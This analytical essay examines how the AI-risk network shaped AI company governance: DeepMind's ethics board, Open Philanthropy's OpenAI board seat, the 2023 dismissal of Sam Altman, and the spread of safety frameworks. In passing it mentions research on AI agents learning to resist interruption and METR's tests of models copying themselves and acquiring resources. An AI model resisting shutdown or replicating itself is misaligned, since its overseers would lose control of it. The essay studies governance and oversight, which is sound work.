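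Some well-known ties came too late to explain the promise of a board. A photograph published by the Future of Life Institute shows all three founders at a conference in January 2015, a year after the sale, with Tallinn, Bostrom, Musk, Nate Soares of MIRI and Google's Kent Walker. The conference might have influenced the SpaceX meeting seven months later. In June 2016 researchers from DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute published a paper on how to interrupt an AI agent without teaching it to resist. The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) described the paper to a wider public. The paper, which appeared on MIRI's website, shows that the network and DeepMind worked together on research.

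### Four counterfactuals

The table gives a judgement on what would have happened to the ethics board if one thing had been missing.

| Missing part | Whether Google agrees to a board | The board's powers on paper | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Almost certainly yes | The same | The same |
| Direct advice from MIRI | Very probably yes | The same | The same |
| The network's early effect on Legg | Probably yes | Perhaps less focused on AGI | The same |
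| The founders' bargaining power | Probably not | Advisory at most | Little or nothing |

Without Tallinn, DeepMind would have had to find another investor for 1% of its shares, which should not have been hard for a company that Facebook, Google and Musk all wanted to buy. The main uncertainty is about any private conversations he may have had with the founders after he invested. If he had never taken an interest in AI, the Future of Life Institute might not have existed, and Hoffman might have made his pledge elsewhere or not at all, but the talks that the pledge was meant to help failed anyway.

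There is no record of MIRI advising DeepMind on the board, so we know of no effect from such advice. The introduction to Thiel by MIRI's founder, Yudkowsky, could have mattered a great deal, because Thiel supplied 70% of DeepMind's first money. But Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit and might well have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky. Even if they needed him, the introduction would help explain how DeepMind got funded, but not why it had an ethics board.

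The network's best claim to influence here is its effect on Legg, and I use invented numbers to illustrate how large that influence might have been. Suppose the founders had a 70% chance of getting Google to agree to a board, given Legg's worry. Without his worry they would have had a 55% chance, since Suleyman would still have pushed for a board and Hassabis would still have wanted independence. If the other conditions hold, the probability that Legg's worry was necessary is (0.70 − 0.55) / 0.70, or about 21%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that he would not have been worried without the network. The probability that its early effect on him was necessary for the board is then about 11%. If Suleyman's efforts would have failed without Legg, and the 55% falls to 20%, that probability rises to about 36%.

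Other cases help only a little in assessing the 55%. The health panel shows that DeepMind's founders were willing to set up an oversight body for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, but they did so two years after the sale. The Guardian reports that Lucid.AI, a startup in Texas, had an ethics board with six named members. One of them, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, had also attended the January 2015 conference, so even this company was not entirely free of ties.

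The network may have had more effect on the board's powers than on its existence. Suleyman's worries about jobs and society would have suited a board that reviewed the products DeepMind was selling. The agreement instead gave the board control of AGI, which did not exist yet, and a concern with AGI was the most obvious thing Legg and the network shared. But the three founders had started the company to build AGI, so they could have thought of giving the board this power without the network's help.

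It also made the board easy for Google to accept. In 2014 Google was giving up some control over something that might never be built, in return for a team it badly wanted. Larry Page, who then ran Google, had a long-standing interest in AI, and Hodson calls him a sympathiser of DeepMind. Even so, if there had been no rival bidders and the researchers would have stayed under any owner, Google would have had little reason to accept such a contract, and Hassabis would probably have got only a friendly statement about ethics.

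Bargaining power also explains what happened after the sale, while the network's influence does not. Between 2014 and 2017 DeepMind's ties to the network multiplied. Its founders attended the network's conferences, its researchers wrote papers with the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hoffman offered his billion at an event run by Tallinn's nonprofit. If such ties had moved Google, the founders should have done better in the later talks than in 2013, but they did worse. This was partly because they were asking for more, but they had also sold the company and come to depend on Alphabet for hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Their remaining leverage was the loyalty of their staff, who might have left with them.

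## OpenAI's board seat and the dismissal of Sam Altman

DeepMind's founders never got a board that could overrule Google, but OpenAI's directors ran the nonprofit at the top of the organisation, answered to no shareholders and could dismiss the chief executive. From 2017 to 2023, at least one of them had close ties to the AI-risk network. In November 2023, two directors with such ties helped to dismiss Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within five days.

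### What $30 million bought

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Under its terms, Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy got no shares. It expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to "help play a role" in how OpenAI approached safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on keeping AI systems under control, among other things. The document is direct evidence that the funder wanted influence, so there is no need to infer this from a map of ties.

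OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing this larger arrangement, which suggests the seat was the funder's idea. In a later account, Altman invited Open Philanthropy to join in and didn't much mind whether it did. If so, the seat might have cost less than $30 million. But the sum was large for OpenAI at the time. Elon Musk, its main early donor, gave $38 million in its first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Karnofsky's vote counts as formal control, and the grant itself as soft influence.

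There was also a selection effect, since Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI partly because its leaders already seemed "highly value-aligned". The page discloses that Open Philanthropy's two advisers at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. It also describes a change in OpenAI's views before the grant. At its launch OpenAI had stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous, but by March 2017 it also expected to keep some technology private for safety. The grant came too late to explain that change, but conversations in the shared house might explain it.

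It is harder to say what Karnofsky achieved as a director. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences" to OpenAI's activities. According to one later defence of the grant, he got other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though it is hard to show what a single director changed.

The largest governance decision of his term was the creation of the capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Without the minutes, outsiders can't tell whether he supported it, improved it, or argued against it and lost. The cap may have mattered little even if he was responsible for it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year with its return capped at 20 times that amount, and its finance chief wrote in an internal email that the limit was not "terribly constraining". *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes the email from a filing by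 Musk's lawyers.

### From one seat to two votes in six

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Karnofsky left in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined late that year. Some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but an email or a shortlist would be better evidence than her old job.

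In early 2023 the board had nine members. Three then left: Reid Hoffman, who had started a rival company; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis, who had worked for Musk and had children with him. Nobody had replaced them by November.

| Director in November 2023 | Known tie to the network | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Had worked at Open Philanthropy; worked at a Georgetown centre founded with its money | Voted for it |
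| Tasha McCauley | Press reports linked her to Effective Ventures, an effective-altruist charity | Voted for it |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | None known, though he shared the worry about advanced AI | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora | None known | Voted for it |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | None known | Lost his own board seat |
| Sam Altman | Had attended a Future of Life Institute conference | Lost his job and his board seat |

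A majority of the six-member board was four, so all four of the others had to agree. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The opportunity might not have lasted, because if two allies of Altman had joined the board, four votes out of eight would not have been a majority.

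The directors were arguing about whom to add to the board. Heath reports that they considered four AI safety experts, including Christiano and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with startup experience and that he contributed to the deadlock.

### Five days in November

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. The independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, then asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in an email designed to disappear. He began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

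On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told him the next day. In their public statement, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider, on Sunday night, but by Tuesday they had agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

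### Fear of AI or distrust of Altman

At the time, Fortune (2023) described a leading theory that the board feared Altman was moving too quickly. In December, Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". On this view, beliefs about AI risk drove the dismissal, and the complaints about candour were a pretext or a side issue.

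A rival explanation is that the directors thought Altman had misled them and would have dismissed any chief executive who did so, whatever the company made. Distrust and fear of AI catastrophe may also have worked together. A director who thinks AI might cause a catastrophe has more reason to insist on accurate information about safety, and so may find a lie harder to forgive.

The directors' ties to AI-risk organisations are weak evidence of whether they dismissed Altman out of fear of AI or out of distrust. Toner's past job at Open Philanthropy is the same under either explanation, and it does not explain why she acted in November 2023. The votes of directors without such ties are better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that D'Angelo had a 20% chance of voting for dismissal if the real reason was fear of AI, and a 60% chance if it was distrust. His vote would then favour distrust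 by a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio should probably be lower, because D'Angelo had his own grievance. In April 2023 Altman and Brockman had tried to get him off the board, citing a conflict of interest with a product his company made.

Sutskever's vote is harder to interpret because he worried about AI himself and later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, but he was not acting for the network. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. He is unlikely to have done that a few weeks before Altman's dismissal if the two were planning it together.

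The complaints from inside the company point towards distrust. In September 2022, over a year before the dismissal, Murati sent Altman a written list of complaints about panic, shifting priorities and decisions made behind her back. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Zilis, who had left the board before the dismissal, also had doubts about Altman's candour. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said the whole board was extremely concerned when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it.

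The timing of the dismissal does little to show whether the board acted out of fear that OpenAI was moving too fast. The board did not dismiss Altman when ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out, which seems to count against that motive. But Sutskever's evidence suggests that there was no majority for dismissal until the three directors left, so a board alarmed by ChatGPT might have had to wait just as long.

### What the law firm's review found

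After Altman returned, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development" or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

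The full report is not public, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to deny that safety was the issue, since customers might otherwise have wondered what the old board knew. The denial is therefore only moderate evidence that safety was not the issue. The summary is more convincing when it accepts that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons, because a company trying to protect Altman would have preferred not to say so.

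Toner and McCauley had given investigators much the same reasons. *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quotes a joint statement in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

### What people said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The court unsealed partial depositions in January 2026, and the case went to trial that spring. In one deposition, a lawyer went through six incidents, and McCauley agreed that each had contributed to the dismissal or added to the board's concerns.

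| Incident | About safety oversight | About candour |
|---|---|---|
| Altman delayed the appointment of a safety expert to the board | Yes | No |
| He said that a safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| He did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped joint safety review | Yes | Yes |
| He did not tell the board before ChatGPT's release | No | Yes |
| He misreported McCauley as saying that Toner should leave the board | No | Yes |
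| He said that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six are about candour, four are about safety oversight, and three are about both. For example, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one of the three changes to GPT-4. This overlap favours the combined explanation. It also fits WilmerHale's finding, because a director can object to being told something false about a safety review without believing the product is dangerous.

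The lawyer drew up the list, though, and six "yes" answers don't show which incident mattered most. McCauley also had a reason to present the dismissal as a response to misconduct, because critics had called it a blunder or a religious crusade. But she did connect candour to AI risk herself. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice, she doubted that the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight when "the stakes" for AI safety were about to get much higher.

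Press accounts of the 2023 dismissal had portrayed Murati as a loyal executive who wanted Altman back. The depositions showed that she had supplied much of the case against him, although she also wanted him to stay. They also showed that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman long before Toner's paper appeared. The board had given only one vague sentence about candour, but the depositions described specific incidents that other people could check. Some of this was already public because Toner had given a similar account on a podcast in 2024, but she could be punished for lying in her testimony.

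There are fewer independent sources than witnesses. Sutskever said that he had got most of his material from Murati and had not spoken to several of the people his memo named. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through safety review. Where McCauley relied on the same screenshots, her testimony and his count as one source. These problems seriously weaken the evidence about what Altman did, but they matter less for explaining the dismissal, which depends on what the directors believed. Toner also had her own grounds, having learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter.

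Sutskever's testimony deserves extra weight because he stood to lose by damaging OpenAI's chief executive. He told the court that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Altman, asked at the trial whether he had misled or deceived people he worked with, replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict does not settle who was right, because those claims concerned the charity's mission rather than the board's reasons for dismissing Altman.

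On this evidence, the directors' distrust of Altman was the immediate cause of his dismissal. Beliefs about AI risk probably made that distrust matter more to at least two of the four directors. The claim that those beliefs alone were enough has the least support, since it does not explain D'Angelo's vote or Murati's complaints.

### The call to Anthropic

The best evidence for the network's critics is Sutskever's testimony that on 18 or 19 November the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Press accounts from that weekend mostly missed this. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call about the merger. Sutskever was unhappy with the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

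In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied arranging the call and said that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that at the trial she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". These statements are compatible if she was willing to discuss a merger but did not want one. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first.

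If the directors had dismissed Altman to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, they would probably have contacted Anthropic before 17 November. No such contact has come to light, and their first choice as interim chief executive was Murati. They turned to Anthropic when, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, the executive team was threatening to resign and Murati had become unwilling to serve. The merger talks are therefore weak evidence about why the directors dismissed Altman.

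They are better evidence that ties affected whom the board considered turning to for help. Toner had worked for Karnofsky's organisation, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. But a board without those ties might also have thought of Dario Amodei, who had been a senior researcher at OpenAI and now ran one of the few companies that could have absorbed it. OpenAI's charter had also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it.

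A remark attributed to Toner is harder to explain without a concern about risk. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, which few directors of an ordinary company would say. Because the remark came after the dismissal, it is better evidence of why she resisted reinstating Altman than of why she voted to dismiss him.

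### If other people had held the seats

If two ordinary independent directors had been on the board instead of Toner and McCauley and had read Sutskever's memo, a reasonable guess is that each would have had a 50% chance of voting to dismiss Altman. It is only a guess, based on the different conclusions reached by people who distrusted Altman but had no ties to the network. D'Angelo and Sutskever voted to dismiss him, Murati wanted him to stay, and Zilis, who no longer had a vote, sent him a kind message after he lost his job.

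Both replacements would have had to vote against Altman. If each had a 50% chance of doing so and they decided independently, the chance that both would is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so there is a 75% chance that the dismissal depended on who held the two seats. If the replacements always voted alike, that figure falls to 50%. If they decided independently but were people Altman preferred, each with a 20% chance of voting against him, it rises to 96%. Sutskever might not have written the memo for such a board, since he was waiting for one less friendly to Altman.

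The seats therefore probably mattered, but this does not show that the network's beliefs did. Toner and McCauley may have been decisive because they were independent of Altman, had no money in OpenAI and did not depend on him for their careers. To isolate the effect of beliefs, we would have to ask whether equally independent directors who were not worried about AI, such as two retired judges, would have acted the same way.

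The 2017 grant had an even smaller effect. It brought Karnofsky onto the board, and he may have helped bring in Toner, but there is no known link between the grant and McCauley's appointment. Toner's vote would not have been decisive if three other directors had not left in 2023, and Open Philanthropy can't have planned for that in 2017.

### Holding a vote and prevailing

The directors had the legal power they needed to dismiss Altman. Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were a majority of the four remaining directors. They gave way because they could not make other staff stay. Microsoft could pay the staff who left, although one internal estimate put the cost of compensating them for their shares at $25 billion or more. Sutskever said he withdrew his support because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

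Staff loyalty was the DeepMind founders' main leverage against Google. Altman had that loyalty at OpenAI, and the directors had done little to win it. They dismissed him without consulting Microsoft or hearing his side, and they did not explain the decision to employees. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. He later said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

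Murati might have changed the result. Toner testified that Murati would not tell her team that her own complaints had helped cause the dismissal. According to Field, Toner said that Murati was watching which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in spreading the blame, but employees would plausibly have listened more readily to Murati, whom they knew, than to directors they rarely saw.

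Dahl's measure of power gives different results depending on the date. On 17 November the vote raised Altman's chance of losing his job that day from almost zero to near certainty. By the end of the month, the vote made almost no difference to whether he was chief executive. In a podcast interview quoted by California Insider, Altman similarly said that the board could legally dismiss him, but "in practice it didn't quite work".

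The vote did have a lasting effect on the board. Both directors with ties to the network lost their seats, which was the opposite of what the network would have wanted. They might have kept those seats for years if they had not voted against Altman.

### The new board and the restructuring

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board. McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor's independence because Altman had proposed him before and Taylor had mentioned that they had known each other for a long time. Altman returned to the board in March 2024, and three new directors joined, with experience in medicine and philanthropy, entertainment law, and online retail. None of the three had a known tie to the network. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the court that the new members lacked their predecessors'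 safety experience.

OpenAI kept some oversight. D'Angelo, the only one of the four who still has a seat, sits on a safety committee that can require the company to fix or delay a model, according to Inside Philanthropy. But the network could no longer count on a vote, and some of its sympathisers inside the company were leaving. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that management had withheld promised resources, and joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2024).

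From then on, outsiders who wanted to affect OpenAI's structure had to persuade someone else with formal control. The most important were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. The attorneys general approved the revised plan that October, and the nonprofit received a 26% stake worth roughly $130 billion, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The attorneys general also obtained regular meetings with the nonprofit's directors and senior staff, and 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their oversight.

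Several campaigns may have shaped these terms. Encode AI filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the original plan. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs Guidelight, helped organise *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025 that asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. A coalition of Californian charities, most of them unconnected to AI risk, had been lobbying the state's attorney general since the winter. When OpenAI changed its plan a few weeks after the letter, it said it had listened to civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

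The order of events is consistent with the campaigners having had influence, and so is the outcome, because the nonprofit's stake was larger than the 10–20% in earlier proposals. But the attorneys general could also have brought this about by doing their jobs. They had a legal duty to protect the charity's assets, and they hired their own financial advisers to check the price. Musk was also suing over the same issue. Any of these pressures might have been enough on its own to make OpenAI retreat. The campaigners would have a stronger case if an early draft of California's agreement with OpenAI had included a proposal that only one of them had made, such as an unusual notice period or a particular right to information.

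## Comparing companies with many ties and few

OpenAI's board voted once on whether to dismiss Altman, so we can only guess what other directors would have done. Comparing similar cases can replace some of this guesswork. If companies with few ties to the network set up ethics boards about as often as companies with many, the network is probably not the main reason such boards exist. But companies with many ties also tend to have founders who worry about AI risk, so selection can bias this comparison too. A few researchers in politics and business got round this problem with natural experiments, in which ties or policies changed for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

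### Departing senators and narrow votes

Former Senate staff who become lobbyists earn a lot of money. Their clients may be paying for access to a senator or simply for ability and expertise, and de Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, described the question as unresolved. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied what happened after the senator left office, when the lobbyist was as able as before but the connection had lost most of its value. They used half-yearly revenue reports from 1998 to 2008 to compare these lobbyists with others whose former employers, in the same party and chamber, had stayed in office.

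Lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average when the senator they had ties to left office, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Revenue had not been falling beforehand, and three years later it was still about 20% lower. Lobbyists whose senator sat on the Finance Committee lost 36%, while those whose senator sat on neither of the two main committees that handle money had no detectable loss. Differences in ability can't easily explain this pattern. But only 88 lobbyists lost a tie this way, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured what clients paid, not what senators did, so they had no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money.

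*Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (Flammer, 2013) compares American companies whose shareholders narrowly passed proposals about social and environmental policy with those whose shareholders narrowly rejected them. Of the 2,729 proposals voted on between 1997 and 2012, most failed badly, but 61 finished within five percentage points of the majority they needed. A company where a proposal gets 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, and Flammer found that the usual differences between companies that passed and rejected proposals disappeared near the threshold. On the day of the vote, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal did 0.92% better than shares in companies that narrowly rejected one.

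The votes were not binding, and companies put only about 52% of these proposals into practice. Flammer therefore estimated the effect of adopting a policy as 0.92% / 0.52, or about 1.77%. This assumes that a vote affects the share price only if the company acts on it, which may be wrong if a defeat embarrasses the managers. A majority of shareholders has far more standing than an outside institute, yet companies still did not adopt nearly half of the proposals it backed.

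Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019) used the same kind of vote to study imitation in *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*. They found that competitors adopted similar practices after a proposal narrowly passed. Because the votes were close, the competitors' shared beliefs are unlikely to explain this.

Research on shared directors has a weaker design but resembles the AI case more closely. In *Agents Without Principles?* (1991), Gerald Davis studied how poison pills spread among large American companies in the 1980s. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires a large stake, which makes a takeover very expensive. Companies were more likely to adopt one if they shared directors with companies that already had one. Similar companies may also choose similar directors, so this could be selection rather than influence. In 1997, however, Davis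 and Henrich Greve reported that golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs in a takeover, had spread mainly between companies in the same area. If shared directors only reflected similarities between companies, we might expect both practices to have spread along the same ties.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studied gifts from large companies' foundations to charities, and the comments that the companies and charities sent to American regulators between 2003 and 2016. A charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same proposed rule as a company if the company had given it money the year before. The study compared the same company and charity in different years, so a lasting similarity in their views can't explain the result. The charity's comments were also closer in content to the company's after a gift. When a charity that had recently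 received a gift commented on a rule, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. A charity may change what it says in return for money, or a company may give to charities that already agree with it when a rule is coming up. The second is a temporary form of selection, though the money may still pay for a comment the charity couldn't otherwise have afforded. Researchers could use the same method to test whether AI companies influence evaluators, by comparing what an evaluator publishes about a company before and after receiving money or access from it.

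### The equivalent at an AI company

The closest equivalent to a departing senator would be a director with ties to the network who suddenly had to leave a company's board because of illness or a job elsewhere. If the company then changed course and similar companies did not, the director had probably influenced it. Toner and McCauley's departure from OpenAI is a poor example because the fight that forced them off the board would have changed the company even if they had stayed.

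Paul Christiano's departure from Anthropic's trust in April 2024 is a better case, because he left for a government post. But the trust had not yet appointed its first director, so he had little power to lose. He is more like a senator in the lobbying study who sat on neither of the money committees.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was a more useful shock because it suddenly cut off a large source of the network's money, and the fraud had nothing to do with how AI companies were governed. A researcher could compare projects that depended on FTX with similar ones that depended on Open Philanthropy. Anthropic had already received Bankman-Fried's investment, and it published its safety framework and described its trust ten months after the collapse. This shows only that it didn't need his continued support to do either.

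Narrow shareholder votes are less promising. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes on general matters, so a shareholder proposal there can't pass without their support. The same is true of the founders of Google and Meta. A close result would depend more on the founders' wishes than on chance.

Ties also change too rarely to provide many natural experiments. De Figueiredo and Richter cite a finding that a firm lobbying the government one year had a 92% chance of lobbying again the next. Even sorting companies by ties is difficult, because we can count only the ties we know about. Bombardini and Trebbi warn that companies worried about boycotts may avoid public donations and use less traceable methods. Similarly, a company that appears to have few ties to the AI-risk network may have private ones, especially now that public ties have become a political liability.

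### Ethics boards at companies with few ties

Several technology companies with much weaker ties to the network than DeepMind also set up ethics boards. Lucid.AI's panel included Liz Gibbons of Unicef, according to The Guardian. By 2018 Microsoft had an internal committee on AI and ethics, called Aether. Eric Horvitz, who helped lead it, said that year that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. If so, Aether did more to restrain its company than DeepMind's board, which met once.

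In 2019 Google set up an external council to consider matters such as facial recognition and fairness. None of its eight members was known for working to prevent an AI catastrophe, and one, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had publicly mocked the idea of such a catastrophe. Google staff had protested against a military contract in 2018, and in 2019 more than 2,000 signed a petition against another council member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

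These companies had ordinary reasons to want advice, including angry staff, worried customers and products that might embarrass them. DeepMind might therefore have had a board even without the network, though these examples don't show how likely that was.

Microsoft's and Google's boards also dealt mostly with products that people were already using or buying, not with AGI, so they are little help in judging whether the network affected the purpose of DeepMind's board.

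These companies weren't fully independent of DeepMind either. Google owned DeepMind, and Kent Walker, who announced the 2019 council, had attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in 2015. DeepMind and Microsoft helped found the Partnership on AI, an industry body whose first co-chairs were Suleyman and Horvitz. If other companies set up boards partly because DeepMind had one, we can't use them to judge what would have happened without DeepMind, or without whoever influenced it.

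### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks offer a better comparison because more companies have published one, and the documents are public.

| Company | First framework | Known ties to the network | Likely outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Many | The first AI safety summit, due that November |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Several, but fewer since November | The same summit; Anthropic's example |
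| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Several | The Seoul summit, four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | Few | Its promise in Seoul, due that month |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | February 2025 (draft) | Some | Its promise in Seoul, due that month |

METR developed what it called a responsible scaling policy in 2023, while it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Under such a policy, a company would promise to stop if tests showed that a model's capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation.

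Anthropic's announcement thanked METR for its help and credited it with originating the approach, although the dates alone would suggest that METR had copied Anthropic. Companies sometimes give credit out of politeness, but Anthropic had also adopted METR's unusual name for the policy, and Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, was one of Anthropic's trustees. This is some of the best available evidence that the network influenced the content of a company's policy. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would have had no policy without the network, because its founders were already worried about AI.

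Governments were also asking for such policies. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and recommended "responsible capability scaling". Government pressure is therefore another possible explanation for the companies' policies, but some of that pressure may itself have come from the network, because Christiano also advised the British government's AI taskforce.

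OpenAI published its framework a month after Toner and McCauley lost their board seats, so it evidently didn't need their votes. But they may have helped to start the work, since both were still directors in October, when OpenAI announced that it was working on such a policy.

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. They also promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft as the summit opened. The promise explains this timing much better than the two companies' ties to AI-risk organisations do, particularly for Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, was a public sceptic of existential risk from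 AI. Several other companies that had made the promise missed the deadline.

The contents of the frameworks match the companies' ties somewhat better. METR specialised in testing whether models could act autonomously, for example by copying themselves to other computers and acquiring resources. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included autonomy in their first frameworks, while Meta's covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was an adviser to xAI, and the final version of its framework, published in August 2025, used a test of honesty that his centre had helped to create. Selection could explain part of this pattern, since companies with staff who worry about autonomous AI would want to test for it, but it less easily explains why xAI chose that particular test.

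Imitation makes the network's total influence harder to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any company would have a 30% chance of publishing a framework without the network. With the network, the chance is 90% for companies with ties and 70% for companies without ties, because they copy the first group. The two groups differ by 20 percentage points, but the network raised the chance by 60 points for companies with ties and 40 points for the rest, so comparing the groups misses most of its effect.

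By 2026 the law had become another reason for companies to publish safety frameworks. Since January, California has required the largest developers to do so, and the European Union's AI rules have similar requirements. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a large company's ties from whether it has a framework. The network may deserve some credit for the laws, since Encode AI campaigned for the Californian one, but that would be influence on legislators rather than on the companies.

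On this evidence, METR probably shaped the content of the first frameworks and may have led companies to publish some of them sooner. The Seoul promise and imitation better explain why companies such as Meta followed.

### Promises that changed

If ties made companies keep their promises, we would expect Anthropic to have weakened its framework least. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities its framework tracked. In February 2026, ten months later, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, though it had originally promised more than OpenAI. Both companies faced competitors that would not wait for them, which may explain the changes better than any difference in ties.

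The late adopters don't clearly look better or worse. xAI missed its own deadline for replacing its draft and published a final version three months later. The delay fits the pattern in executive pay plans, where late adopters were more likely to want legitimacy than a working policy, but one missed deadline is weak evidence.

Some revisions gave outsiders more to do. Anthropic began publishing reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect changes discussed in the update. METR didn't say that its criticism had caused those changes. An investigator with both versions of the report could check whether Anthropic rewrote the passages METR had criticised or mostly changed others.

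### Embedded evaluators

OpenAI has allowed independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Meta's participation shows that a company can give access to one of the network's evaluators without having many ties to the network.

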